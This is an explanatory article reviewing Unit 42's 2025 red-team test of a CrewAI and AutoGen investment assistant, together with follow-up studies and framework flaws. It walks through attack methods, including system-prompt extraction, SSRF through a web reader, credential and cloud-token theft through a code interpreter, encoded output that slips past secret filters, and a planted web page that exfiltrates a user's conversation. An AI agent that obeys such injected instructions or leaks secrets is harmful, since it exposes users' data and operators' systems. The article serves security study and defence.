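# Unit 42's 2025 Demonstration of Attacks on CrewAI and AutoGen Agents

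## What did Unit 42 build and test?

*AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats* is a research article on the security of AI agents, published on 1 May 2025 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The team built two versions of one such program, an investment assistant, using CrewAI for one and AutoGen for the other. Both are open-source software libraries for building agents. The team ran nine attacks against each version. Its main claim is that most of the weaknesses are "largely framework-agnostic", meaning that they appear whichever library a developer picks. The team attributed them to insecure design, misconfiguration, unsafe tools and the limited ability of language models to resist injected instructions, and did not blame CrewAI or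 AutoGen themselves.

Jay Chen and Royce Lu wrote the article, according to the copy of its header in Longterm Wiki's *EchoLeak exploit (CVE-2025-32711)*. Chen researches cloud and AI security at Palo Alto Networks, and pretalx's speaker page *Jay Chen* lists a 2025 talk by Chen and Lu on taking over agents in Amazon's Bedrock service.

Unit 42 attacked its own software in a laboratory, not a deployed product. The users, portfolios and transactions in the database were synthetic, so no investor lost any data. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI applications, and the article recommends several of them, which is a reason to read its advice with some care. Anyone can test the attacks by rebuilding the assistant from the public code.

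### Agents, tools and injected instructions

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web reader, a database query, or a code interpreter that runs code the model has written. Each tool has a schema, a short description of its name, purpose and inputs. The model receives these schemas with the developer's instructions. It responds to a request with either an answer or a tool call, which specifies the tool and the inputs to pass to it. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the text the model processes next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and AutoGen provide the software for this process and a way for several agents to exchange work.

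The developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text. Nothing in that text reliably makes the model obey the rules and only summarise the page. Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, a user types text meant to make the model depart from its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. The victim may then be a user who made a harmless request, such as asking for the day's news. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) credit the idea of indirect injection to Greshake and colleagues, who argued that applications built around language models blur the line between data and instructions.

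In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker is a user of the assistant. In the other, the attacker is anyone who can plant text on a page the assistant may visit. Unit 42 also found that attacks don't always require prompt injection. A plain request can be enough if the developer's instructions are loose or a tool doesn't check who is requesting a record.

### How the two frameworks pass work between agents

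Many applications split a job among several agents. An orchestration agent talks to the user and passes work to specialist agents. CrewAI and AutoGen differ in how they pass that work.

CrewAI uses delegation. The orchestration agent assigns a subtask to a specialist, waits for the result, and controls the job throughout. Specialists do not communicate directly, so if the news specialist needs something from the database, the request has to go through the orchestration agent. Nguyen and Husain point out that the orchestration agent often rewords or summarises the user's request before passing it on. A specialist may therefore never receive the user's own words.

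AutoGen's Swarm pattern uses handoffs. The orchestration agent has a tool for each of the other agents, with a name that begins "transfer_to_". Calling a tool passes control of the conversation to that agent, which receives the whole history, including the original request, and keeps control until it finishes or transfers control again. In the AutoGen system that Nguyen and Husain built for their tests, one specialist could also hand over directly to another.

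In CrewAI, the orchestration agent delegates a task to another agent and waits for the reply, whereas in AutoGen it hands the conversation over to the other agent. This difference has a small consequence for security. A user who gets AutoGen's orchestration agent to list its handoff tools and their descriptions learns which other agents exist and what each one does.

### The investment assistant

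Unit 42 designed the assistant for several users, each with a portfolio in a shared database. It had three agents and five tools.

| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration agent | Interprets the user's request, passes work on, combines the results and replies | None of the five |
| News agent | Finds and summarises financial news about a company or industry | A search engine tool that returns web addresses from Google; a web reader that extracts the text of a page |
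| Stock agent | Shows and manages the user's portfolio | A database tool that reads and updates holdings, buys and sells shares and lists transactions; a stock tool that fetches past prices from Nasdaq; a code interpreter that runs Python to draw charts |

One of the sample requests in the article asks the assistant to recommend a rebalancing strategy based on current market sentiment. Unit 42 does not include a log of such a run, but the agents' jobs imply how it would go. The user would type the request at a command line. The orchestration agent would need the user's holdings and the current market sentiment, neither of which is in the conversation yet. It would first ask the stock agent, which would call the database tool and get back a list of shares. The news agent would then search for recent coverage of those companies, get a list of web addresses, open some of them with the web reader,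 and summarize the sentiment in a few lines. The orchestration agent would use the holdings and the sentiment to suggest a strategy.

On CrewAI, each specialist returns its result to the orchestration agent before the next step begins. On AutoGen, the conversation moves to the stock agent and from there to the news agent, either directly or through the orchestration agent.

Even this harmless request requires the assistant to query a database that holds other people's records, then read web pages written by strangers. A request for a chart would add a third risk, because the stock agent would write and run a program. The code interpreter runs inside a container, a packaged environment meant to isolate the program from the rest of the machine. The protection depends on what the developer has allowed the container to access.

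Both versions used the same instructions, language models and tools. The assistant remembered a conversation only until the user left it, and Unit 42 assumed that every malicious request came at the start of a new session. This kept earlier messages from influencing the results, but it also excluded two kinds of attack that a real service might face. A user could wear down the model's safeguards over many turns, or an attacker could plant something in long-term memory for a later conversation. The assumption is also a little at odds with the web page attack, which aims to steal the user's conversation history, because a new session has very little history to steal.

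Unit 42 released the source code and datasets on GitHub. The release includes a second, "reinforced" set of agent instructions with tighter limits on what each agent may do.

### What the design can show

Unit 42 used the same instructions, models and tools with both frameworks, which is the right way to isolate the framework's effect. If an attack had worked on CrewAI and failed on AutoGen, the framework would have been the most likely cause. An attack that works on both shows that neither framework, as Unit 42 set it up, stops that attack. This matters because a developer might easily assume that a widely used library inspects the data that passes through it.

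Both versions of the assistant used the same tools for looking up transactions, and those tools had two conventional software flaws. One flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a database wrongly executes a user's input as part of a query. The other was broken object-level authorization (BOLA), a failure to check whether the requester may see the record requested. Switching frameworks could not have removed these flaws, so part of the conclusion was built into the test's design. Only an extra check by the framework or a refusal by the model could have blocked the attacks. For these two attacks, the finding is that CrewAI and AutoGen do not protect an application from a flawed tool, which is much narrower than a finding that the choice of framework makes no difference to security.

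Unit 42 writes that it used CrewAI's own implementations of the search tool and the web reader, and that the CrewAI and AutoGen versions shared their tools, so the AutoGen version also fetched web pages with a CrewAI component. The web reader had unrestricted network access, which one of the attacks depends on. Whether this is a weakness of the tool or of the framework depends partly on how one defines "framework". Unit 42 counts it as an unsafe tool, which is reasonable if the framework is only the code that connects models, agents and tools. But a developer who installs CrewAI and uses its ready-made web reader may well think of the two as one product.

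The two versions were also less alike than Unit 42's description of them as "functionally identical" suggests. The frameworks pass work between agents differently, so some attacks needed different wording on each. For example, to make the assistant reveal its list of agents, the attacker asks CrewAI's orchestration agent not to delegate the question, but asks about the handoff tools on AutoGen. Real attackers adapt their wording too, so the demonstration still shows that an attack is possible. The different wording would matter in a comparison of how well the frameworks resist attacks, because the wording changes along with the framework.

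Unit 42 attacked an application built on CrewAI and AutoGen, and reports no audit of the frameworks' source code. Its evidence supports the claim that the nine attacks did not need a bug in either framework. A test of this kind cannot establish that the frameworks have no flaws of their own, though Unit 42 states without qualification that they are not vulnerable.

### The missing numbers and the unnamed model

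Unit 42 gives no success rates and does not say how many times it tried each attack. A language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so an attack that works once may not work again, as a flaw in ordinary software usually would. An attacker who can open new sessions at will may not care whether an attack succeeds every time or once in thirty attempts, but a developer needs the rate to tell whether a change has made the assistant safer. The main claim, that "most" of the weaknesses are "largely" independent of the framework, is also imprecise, because the team gives no counts and does not identify the exceptions. It also says that the reinforced instructions make attacks harder, but reports no results to support this.

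The team similarly claims that the risks are not specific to any one model. This claim has even less support, because the article does not compare models or identify which model or models ran the assistant.

Nguyen and Husain write that Unit 42 tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it carried out attacks as an agent that it consistently refused as a chatbot. The first claim is plausible for an experiment published in the spring of 2025, but the only source they cite for it is Unit 42's article, which does not contain it. The identification of GPT-4o therefore remains second-hand.

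The second statement deserves more suspicion because Unit 42 describes no test in chat mode. The closest it comes is a remark that most leading models have safeguards against printing secrets such as passwords. The team got around these safeguards in one attack by having the output encoded, but that happened inside an agent and doesn't show how the same request would fare in a chat window. The chat comparison would support a much stronger thesis, that giving a model tools weakens its existing safety training. Testing that would require putting the same requests to the same model with and without tools and counting the refusals. Without such a baseline, the demonstration shows that an agent can carry out these attacks, but not whether being an agent made the model more likely to comply.

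The public code lets other people test the assistant with different models. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) ran the AutoGen version on GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2. They replaced the original nine attack scenarios with their own automatically generated ones, so their work extends the experiment but does not repeat it.

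## How did the nine attacks work?

Most of the nine attacks involved more than one missing safeguard, so the fourth column of the table lists the one whose absence led most directly to the harm.

| Attack | Attacker | Component abused | Failed control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the agents | User | Orchestration agent | No rule against disclosure | Names and roles of all the agents |
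| Extracting instructions | User | All three agents | No rule against disclosure, no limit on forwarded requests | Each agent's instructions |
| Extracting tool schemas | User | All three agents | No rule against disclosure, no limit on forwarded requests | Names, inputs and outputs of the tools |
| Reaching the internal network | User | Web reader | No restriction on addresses | Content from a private web server |
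| Reading mounted files | User | Code interpreter | Credentials left in a directory shared with the container | Credential files |
| Stealing a cloud token | User | Code interpreter | Container able to reach the metadata service | Access token of a service account |
| SQL injection | User | Database tool | No check on input before it enters a query | Rows from a table of all users' transactions |
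| BOLA | User | Database tool | No check on who owns the record | Another user's transaction |
| Stealing a conversation | Anyone able to plant text on a page the assistant reads | Web reader | No separation of page text from instructions | Summary of the user's conversation |

### Agents, instructions and tool schemas

The orchestration agent needs a list of the other agents and what they do so that it can pass work to them. In the simplest attack, the attacker asks it for that list.

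A user can talk only to the orchestration agent, so an attacker must reach the specialist agents through it. Unit 42 found that, without strict delegation rules, the orchestration agent typically forwards a request to whichever agent the request names. An attacker who knows the agents' names can therefore ask each one in turn for its instructions and tool schemas.

None of this exposes an investor's records, and Unit 42 counts only the assistant's owner as a victim. The information is useful mainly for later attacks. An agent's instructions or a tool's description often give the path of the directory shared with the code interpreter, where an attacker would look for credentials. The SQL injection and BOLA attacks each use a particular database function, and the web page attack names the web reader and formats its input correctly. *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42's March 2026 study of injected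 instructions on live websites, puts leaking a model's system prompt (the developer's instructions to it) in its most severe class because an attacker can use the text to craft better attacks.

That rating seems high for this assistant. The team had written the application and already knew its agents and tools, so the later attacks did not depend on the earlier ones. The article does not show an outsider working through the whole sequence. An outsider could also guess a good deal, because an assistant that displays transactions must have some function for looking them up. A model can often choose the right tool from a plain description of the task.

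### The web reader and the private server

Many organisations run web servers that only machines on their own network can reach. In the fourth attack, the user asks the assistant to read a "news" website and gives the address of such a server. The orchestration agent treats this as a news request and passes it to the news agent. The web reader then fetches the page from inside the network, and the assistant returns the text to the user, who could not have opened the page directly.

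This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach. In an ordinary web application, SSRF usually depends on an oversight in code that was never meant to fetch arbitrary addresses, but this tool is designed to fetch any address it receives. Unit 42 needed no special instruction to steer the request to the right agent, and notes that an attacker could use the same tool to scan the internal network and list what is there. The web reader should refuse private addresses, a long-standing safeguard that was missing here.

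### Files in the code interpreter's container

The code interpreter runs inside a container but has to exchange files with the rest of the application. Developers commonly allow this by mounting a directory, which makes a folder on the host machine visible inside the container. If that folder also holds passwords, keys or configuration files, any program in the container can read them.

The attacker asks the stock agent to search the mounted directory for credentials and return them in encoded form. The encoding bypasses the model's safeguards against printing secrets. The search doesn't require breaking out of the container, because the developer chose to share the directory, probably without remembering everything in it.

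### From a user's request to a cloud access token

The token theft also uses the code interpreter, and could do much more damage. It applies when the assistant runs on a cloud virtual machine. Such a machine can have a service account, an identity that gives a program permission to use other cloud services. The program proves its identity with an access token, which it gets from the metadata service. This service gives programs information about the machine they run on.

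Requesting a token from the metadata server is normal. Google Cloud's documentation shows developers how to write a program that does this, extracts the token from the response and uses it to call a storage service. The attack follows the same procedure for the attacker's benefit.

1. The attacker asks the assistant to run code that fetches the machine's token. A content filter, which inspects messages on their way in and out, could block the request here if it recognised it.
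2. The orchestration agent passes the request to the stock agent, which has the code interpreter. Narrower instructions might make the orchestration agent refuse anything unrelated to investments.
3. The stock agent calls the interpreter. Its instructions could reserve the interpreter for portfolio charts, although a model may not obey them.
4. The interpreter runs the code in its container, and the code contacts the metadata service. A network rule that blocks this connection ends the attack, whatever the models have agreed to do.
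5. The metadata service checks that the request carries a special header, which the attacker has included, and returns the token. If the developer had given the machine no service account, there would be no token to return.
6. The token passes through the stock agent into the reply. A filter on outgoing text could catch it, unless the attacker has asked for it in encoded form.
7. The attacker presents the token to other cloud services and acts as the service account. Minimal permissions would limit the damage.

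The network rule in step 4 looks like the best single control because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on recognising hostile text, and drawing a chart doesn't require a cloud token. The team probably used the code interpreter for this attack because of the header in step 5. A program can send any header, but a web reader that accepts only an address gives the attacker no way to add one.

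Unit 42 reports taking the token but not using it. Step 7 is therefore hypothetical. According to the article, an attacker could impersonate the agent or its tools, or go on to compromise the underlying cloud infrastructure.

Unit 42's later study *Double Agents* shows more fully what an attacker can access with a stolen token. The team deployed an agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents, and gave it a tool that queried the metadata service. The agent obtained credentials for a Google-managed account that has broad permissions by default. The team could use them to read all the data in the customer project's storage and download restricted software images belonging to Google.

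The team found a reference to another restricted storage area but lacked permission to open it. The token's scopes, which set the Google services it can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account had no permissions in those services by default. Google recommended replacing the default account with a dedicated one that has only the permissions the agent needs.

Because the researchers had built this agent to be malicious, the experiment is good evidence of what follows a theft but doesn't test how easily a user could persuade an ordinary agent to commit one. The damage also depended on Vertex AI's default permissions, and the investment assistant's service account may have had fewer.

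### Other users' transactions

Two attacks go after the database, and both obtain records that belong to other users. They look very different from the outside.

In the SQL injection attack, the user tells the assistant to call the database tool's function for viewing transactions with input that contains commands in SQL, the language of database queries. The database runs them and returns rows from the table that holds every user's transaction history. Unit 42 limited the query to 20 rows so the result would fit within the model's output limit. The agent only passes the hostile input to a flawed function, much as a form on an ordinary website would.

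A filter or a simple format check can detect an input full of database commands, because a function that expects a date or an account number shouldn't receive any.

In the BOLA attack, the user asks for someone else's transaction by its number, and the assistant calls a function that retrieves the record without checking whom it belongs to. The same request would be legitimate if the record's owner had typed it. Unit 42 notes that this makes BOLA attacks hard to detect, and the only defence it lists is to scan the tool for vulnerabilities.

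The flaw should be fixed in the backend, the software that handles data for the assistant. The function should take the user's identity from the login, compare it with the record's owner, and deny access if they differ. It should not accept the identity from the model, because a user might prompt the model to supply a different one.

### A web page that steals a conversation

In the ninth attack, the attacker compromises a website that the intended victims often visit and plants instructions in one of its pages. When a victim asks the assistant for news, the web reader fetches that page. The planted text tells the assistant to load a second page, from a site the attacker controls, with a summary of the victim's conversation added to the URL. The assistant writes the summary and calls the web reader again to load that URL.

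The theft is complete as soon as the web reader sends that second request, because the address it sends to the attacker's server contains the summary. The server's reply doesn't matter, and the user may still get a good summary of the news.

In Unit 42's diagram, the planted text goes from the news agent to the orchestration agent and then back to the web reader. That route makes sense on CrewAI, where only the orchestration agent has the conversation history. On AutoGen, the step through the orchestration agent should be unnecessary because the news agent also has the whole history.

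The attack needs the web reader twice, first to bring in the hostile text and then to send out the private text. A developer who can't stop the model from following the planted instructions could still limit which addresses the web reader may visit. This is hard to do for a news tool, which has to open pages the developer doesn't know about.

### Planted instructions on live websites

By 2026, researchers had found many such instructions on the public web, but few were meant to steal data. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, added results from two search services for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Many were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, and others came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Only 13 were meant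 to extract data, of which nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted secrets.

The same study had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The investment assistant's web reader extracts plain text, the condition in which models complied more often. Because most of the injections were crude, the low rates are only weak evidence that a particular assistant would resist an attacker who has studied it.

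Google ran its own search of a public web archive, which leaves out most social media, and found a small number of unsophisticated attempts at data theft. Its example is a website author's experiment. Google also measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but didn't give the underlying counts.

Unit 42 is more alarmed in its March 2026 study, which describes attackers as actively using the technique. One page it found contained a request for AI systems to provide a company's contact data. Another, which advertised a scam product, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking agent.

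Some of the later cases look more like organised crime than pranks. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns, a payment scam and a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. This tactic exposes any assistant that, like the news agent, chooses what to read from Google results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists the theft of API keys, which programs use to access online services, among the aims of ten newly found injections. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

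There is good evidence that people are trying indirect injection on real sites, but much less evidence that they have succeeded in stealing anything. A search of web pages can count planted instructions but can't show whether an agent obeyed them. The objectives that Khodayari and colleagues catalogued do not include stealing a conversation by putting it in a web address.

### Is prompt injection always necessary?

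Unit 42 says prompt injection is "not always necessary" because an attacker can exploit loosely written agent instructions with a plain request. Yet its summary table lists prompt injection as a threat in all nine scenarios, including the one that exploits broken object-level authorization (BOLA).

The article defines prompt injection as hidden or misleading instructions intended to make an application depart from its intended behaviour. A BOLA request contains no such instructions, and the assistant looks up a transaction, as its developer intended. By the article's own definition, then, the table is wrong to attribute BOLA to prompt injection. The table also lists stricter agent instructions and content filtering as defences against the other eight attacks but not against BOLA, which suggests that injection is not the cause.

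The web page attack, by contrast, works only if the model follows planted instructions. For several of the other attacks, the need for prompt injection depends on what the developer has prohibited. If nobody told the orchestration agent to keep the list of agents private, a user can ask for it without making the model break a rule. Once the developer adds that rule, the attacker needs prompt injection to get around it. The request to read a private server is nearly as ordinary as asking for the list, except that the attacker pretends the address is a news site.

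The finding is right, but its clearest example doesn't fit the explanation. BOLA succeeds because the backend is missing a check, and loosely written instructions contribute little. Even if a developer carefully rewrote the stock agent's instructions, the function would still return any transaction requested by number. The model can't reliably identify a transaction's owner from the number alone.

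## Does the choice of framework matter?

Unit 42 calls most of the weaknesses framework-agnostic and says that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen is "inherently vulnerable". For example, the missing ownership check in the database tool would expose other people's transactions on either framework.

On this view, the weaknesses have three different causes, which the word "architectural" does not distinguish: models that follow injected instructions, insecure application design, and unsafe tools.

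A framework could affect all three. It determines which text reaches each model, it sets the defaults that developers start from, and it often comes with ready-made tools. Nguyen and Husain use "architectural" differently, to mean how a framework passes work between agents. They argue that AutoGen's way of doing this makes it safer than CrewAI, which is nearly the opposite of Unit 42's view.

### The same attacks on both frameworks

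Nguyen and Husain published the most direct comparison of the two frameworks in December 2025, using attacks closely modelled on Unit 42's. They built the same seven-agent mock university information system in both frameworks and ran 13 attacks on each version with five models, once per combination, for 130 tests in total. The AutoGen version rejected 52.3% of the attacks and the CrewAI version 30.8%.

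The totals hide large differences between models.

| Model | Successful attacks on AutoGen (of 13) | Successful attacks on CrewAI (of 13) | Extra successes on CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| All five | 31 | 45 | 14 |

Every attack that worked on AutoGen also worked on CrewAI with the same model, and in 14 cases an attack worked only on CrewAI. If each of those cases had been equally likely to favor either framework, all 14 would have gone the same way about once in 8,000 tries. Results from the same model aren't independent, so that figure overstates the evidence against chance, but chance is still a poor explanation for why the CrewAI version was more compliant.

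Whatever caused the difference, it mostly affected Grok 2 and Nova Pro, which account for ten of the 14 extra successes. With GPT-4o, the only extra success on CrewAI was the attack that hides instructions in a web page. A developer using GPT-4o would have gained very little by switching frameworks, which roughly fits Unit 42's claim.

Differences in wording seriously weaken the comparison, because only two of the 13 requests were worded the same on both frameworks. One asked the assistant to read a page at a private address, and it worked with three models on AutoGen and four on CrewAI. The other asked for a student's details, and it worked with two models on AutoGen and three on CrewAI. In both cases, the additional model was Nova Pro. Nguyen and Husain describe the second request as a baseline test that asks for legitimate data, so it is hardly an attack.

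In at least one of the other attacks, both the target and the wording differed between frameworks. The attacker asked the CrewAI orchestration agent to list its own tools, but asked the AutoGen orchestration agent to pass the question to the academic advising agent.

The scoring is also a problem, because it measures how readily a model complies and gives little evidence of whether the tools were safe. An attack counted as a success if the agent tried to carry it out, even if another safeguard then blocked it. The database tools used parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the commands in a query, so SQL injection should have failed at the database. The results still include four successful SQL injections because the agents passed the hostile input along.

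Some of the attacks counted as successes produced only made-up output. On CrewAI, Grok 2 invented the contents of a web page at an internal address that didn't exist. When asked to search files for secrets, it returned an encoded "Hello world!" Counting both as rejections would raise CrewAI's rejection rate only from 30.8% to 33.8%, so most of the gap with AutoGen would remain.

Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to AutoGen's handoffs, because a model can refuse at each one. They also suspect that CrewAI's rewording of requests can make a hostile one look harmless to a specialist. Both explanations are plausible, but Nguyen and Husain didn't test either. Three of the 14 extra successes also came from requests that the orchestration agent was supposed to answer alone on both frameworks, so handoffs can't explain those. A better test would be to give CrewAI's specialists the full conversation,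 change nothing else, and see whether they refuse more often.

### A benchmark with the opposite ranking

A month earlier, *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had found CrewAI to be the safer framework. Its benchmark has 300 adversarial cases in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, each run on a system of four agents. Some cases use direct or indirect prompt injection or a false claim of authority. In the rest, the attacker controls one or more of the agents, a much stronger position than any attacker had in Unit 42's test.

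The team's safety score gives full credit when the system refuses at once and half credit when it refuses partway through. It deducts half a point when the agents try to comply but fail, and a full point when the attack succeeds. The team then rescales the result to between 0 and 100%, so a score of 30% doesn't mean the agents refused 30% of the attacks.

CrewAI averaged 37.09% with a central orchestration agent and 35.98% with agents that work in a fixed order. Most of its lead over AutoGen comes from one small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 76.94% and 91.49% in the two CrewAI arrangements but between 13.86% and 32.3% on AutoGen. No other model shows a similar jump. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute Llama's strong results on CrewAI to more frequent refusals, but don't explain why the framework would make it refuse so much more.

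Six other models ran on both frameworks. Their averages, recalculated from the published scores, are much closer.

| How the agents share work | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Central orchestration agent | 30.9% (Magentic-One) | 30.5% |
| Fixed order | 21.3% (Round Robin) | 26.7% |
| Handoffs | 27.7% (Swarm) | No equivalent |

CrewAI's lead disappears when a central agent orchestrates the others, but remains about five points when the agents work in a fixed order. The fairest comparison with the other studies is between CrewAI's central orchestration and AutoGen's Swarm, the pair that Nguyen and Husain tested. CrewAI leads by less than three points in that comparison, so Nguyen and Husain's ranking doesn't hold for a different set of attacks and models.

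The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the library. Across all ten models that the team ran on AutoGen, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.4% of the time with the Magentic-One arrangement and 56.4% with Round Robin. The model also mattered. With CrewAI's central orchestration, attacks succeeded 41.69% of the time against GPT-4o and 20.47% against Qwen3-32B.

A third comparison, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), appeared in March 2025, before Unit 42's article. It tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The attacker disguises a web page or file as a false error message with instructions to run some code in order to continue. One agent reports the error, and the system treats the report as trustworthy and runs the code. Malicious web pages succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the framework and arrangement.

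Attacks using a malicious local file succeeded 58% to 77% of the time on AutoGen and CrewAI, but only 3% of the time on MetaGPT. This is the clearest sign in any of the three studies that a framework can make a particular attack less likely to succeed. But with GPT-4o, MetaGPT still ran the code from the malicious web page 90% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues' results also conflict with Nguyen and Husain's ranking. With GPT-4o-mini, the web page attack succeeded 43% of the time on CrewAI and at least 88% of the time in each of AutoGen's three arrangements. The attack instructions again differed between frameworks, so the results don't establish that CrewAI is safer either.

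The three studies disagree about which framework is safer, and all of them found that many attacks succeeded on both, so a developer has no good reason to pick either one for its refusal rate. The choice of framework can still matter, because the way agents share work clearly affects some attacks.

### Flaws in the projects themselves

Refusal rates mainly reflect the first of the three causes, a model's willingness to follow hostile instructions. A framework's defaults and tools need a different kind of check, and in 2026 researchers found flaws in both CrewAI and AutoGen.

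The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described four flaws in CrewAI in a March note, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). Two concern CrewAI's code interpreter, which was meant to run code in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the interpreter fell back to a weaker sandbox that hostile code could escape. It also failed to check that Docker was still running. A third flaw let CrewAI's document search tools fetch content from internal addresses, and a fourth let a file-loading tool read any file on the server. An attacker could combine the four by using prompt injection on an agent that had the code interpreter.

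The CERT Coordination Center attributes one of the flaws to the code interpreter and the other three to improper default settings. This blurs Unit 42's distinction between a flawed framework and a misconfigured application. Unit 42 blames misconfigurations "introduced during agent development", which suggests a developer's mistake, but a developer who keeps an unsafe default did not introduce it. Unit 42 nearly concedes this when it warns that the default settings of frameworks' sandboxes are often insufficient.

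CrewAI's maintainers at first defended the fallback as documented behaviour and planned only to tighten it, but they later removed the code interpreter. CrewAI's *Changelog* dates the removal to version 1.14.0, released on 7 April 2026, which also added checks on file paths and web addresses. The maintainers told CERT in May that the checks covered more than 20 tools and that current releases fixed all four flaws. Developers can still switch the checks off.

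The AutoGen case is further from the framework's core. In June 2026 Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, a separate interface for building and trying out AutoGen agents. The interface included a local service that could start programs on the developer's machine. It accepted connections only from that machine, which would normally keep out a hostile website. But if a browsing agent on the machine opened the attacker's page, code in the page could connect to the service locally. The service required no login and ran whatever command it received.

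Microsoft reports that the maintainers fixed the vulnerable code during development and that it never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which developers install Python software. This is true of the stable version Microsoft inspected, but The Hacker News (2026) found the code in two pre-release versions on PyPI, which developers get only if they specifically request them. Microsoft knew of no real attacks. Unit 42's assistant ran from a command line and did not require AutoGen Studio.

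### Where does a framework end?

If a framework is only the code that connects models, agents and tools, then CrewAI's code interpreter is a tool and AutoGen Studio is an add-on. Under that definition, Unit 42's claim holds almost entirely, but it has little to do with what developers install.

CrewAI's address checks now seem to cover ScrapeWebsiteTool, the web reader in Unit 42's assistant. The evidence is VulnCheck's *CrewAI &lt; 1.15.1 SSRF Filter Bypass via HTTP Redirect in Scrape Tools* (2026), which describes a gap in those checks. Before version 1.15.1, CrewAI checked an address once and then let the tool fetch the original link, so an attacker could supply a public link that passed the check and then redirected the tool to a private server.

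A bypass of this kind makes sense only if the scraping tools were already using the check. CrewAI fixed the redirect problem on 26 June and tightened the check again on 19 August, so that it applies to every redirect and to the address the tool finally connects to. These notices don't name ScrapeWebsiteTool, but they refer to scraping in general, which is that tool's whole purpose. Unit 42's attack gave the assistant a private address directly, so it should fail on an up-to-date CrewAI with the checks switched on. The checks wouldn't stop an attacker from stealing a conversation through a planted web page, because the attacker's server has a public address.

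This safeguard wouldn't necessarily favour CrewAI over AutoGen. Both versions of the assistant used the same web reader, so updating it should protect both. Even the public records differ on which software has the redirect flaw. VulnCheck lists it under CrewAI, while GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Crewai-Tools package* (2026) lists it under the separate package that contains CrewAI's tools.

A defender of Unit 42 can fairly reply that flaws found in 2026 don't refute a claim about "most" of the weaknesses in a 2025 test. None of the nine attacks needed the newly found flaws in the code interpreter or AutoGen Studio. The CERT note doesn't show whether CrewAI's flaws existed when Unit 42 ran its test.

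The reply works for "most" but not for Unit 42's unqualified statement that the frameworks "are NOT vulnerable", at least if a framework includes the tools it ships with. In early 2026, even if a developer had written strict agent instructions and carefully set up CrewAI's container, the code interpreter would have kept running code in the weaker sandbox if Docker stopped.

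## Which defences did the report recommend, and what can each stop?

Unit 42 recommends five defences and warns that none is enough alone. It lists content filtering and stricter agent instructions against eight of the nine attacks each, and the other three defences against two each.

| Defence | Where it acts | Attacks it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (prompt hardening) | The text that tells each agent what to do | All except BOLA | The model follows the attacker's text anyway |
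| Content filtering | Messages on their way into and out of the agents | All except BOLA | The request looks harmless, or the output is encoded |
| Input checks | The tool, just before it runs | Private server, SQL injection | The check overlooks a case, such as a redirect |
| Vulnerability scanning | The tool's code and behaviour, during testing | SQL injection, BOLA | The scan misses the flaw, or nobody fixes it |
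| Sandboxing | The container that runs the model's code | Mounted files, cloud token | The container can still reach something it doesn't need |

Stricter instructions and filters cover so many attacks because nearly every attack starts with text, but they won't necessarily stop every attack they cover. Unit 42 lists no other defence for four of the attacks. Three of these only expose details of the assistant's design, but the fourth uses a web page to steal a user's conversation.

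### Instructions and filters

Unit 42 advises developers to harden each agent's instructions by forbidding the agent to reveal its instructions, fellow agents or tool schemas, defining its job narrowly, and specifying what it may pass to a tool. It concedes that advanced injections could still get through.

Clear instructions can help a great deal when nobody is trying to defeat them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant 100 threads that each mixed an authorised internal task with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of the threads, but in 12% when the user had said that external messages needed approval. The same rule cut GPT-5.4's rate from 34% to zero.

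Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests, but injections that arrived through tool outputs still worked in 43% of attempts. The test can't show how much the instructions helped, because it didn't include a version without them.

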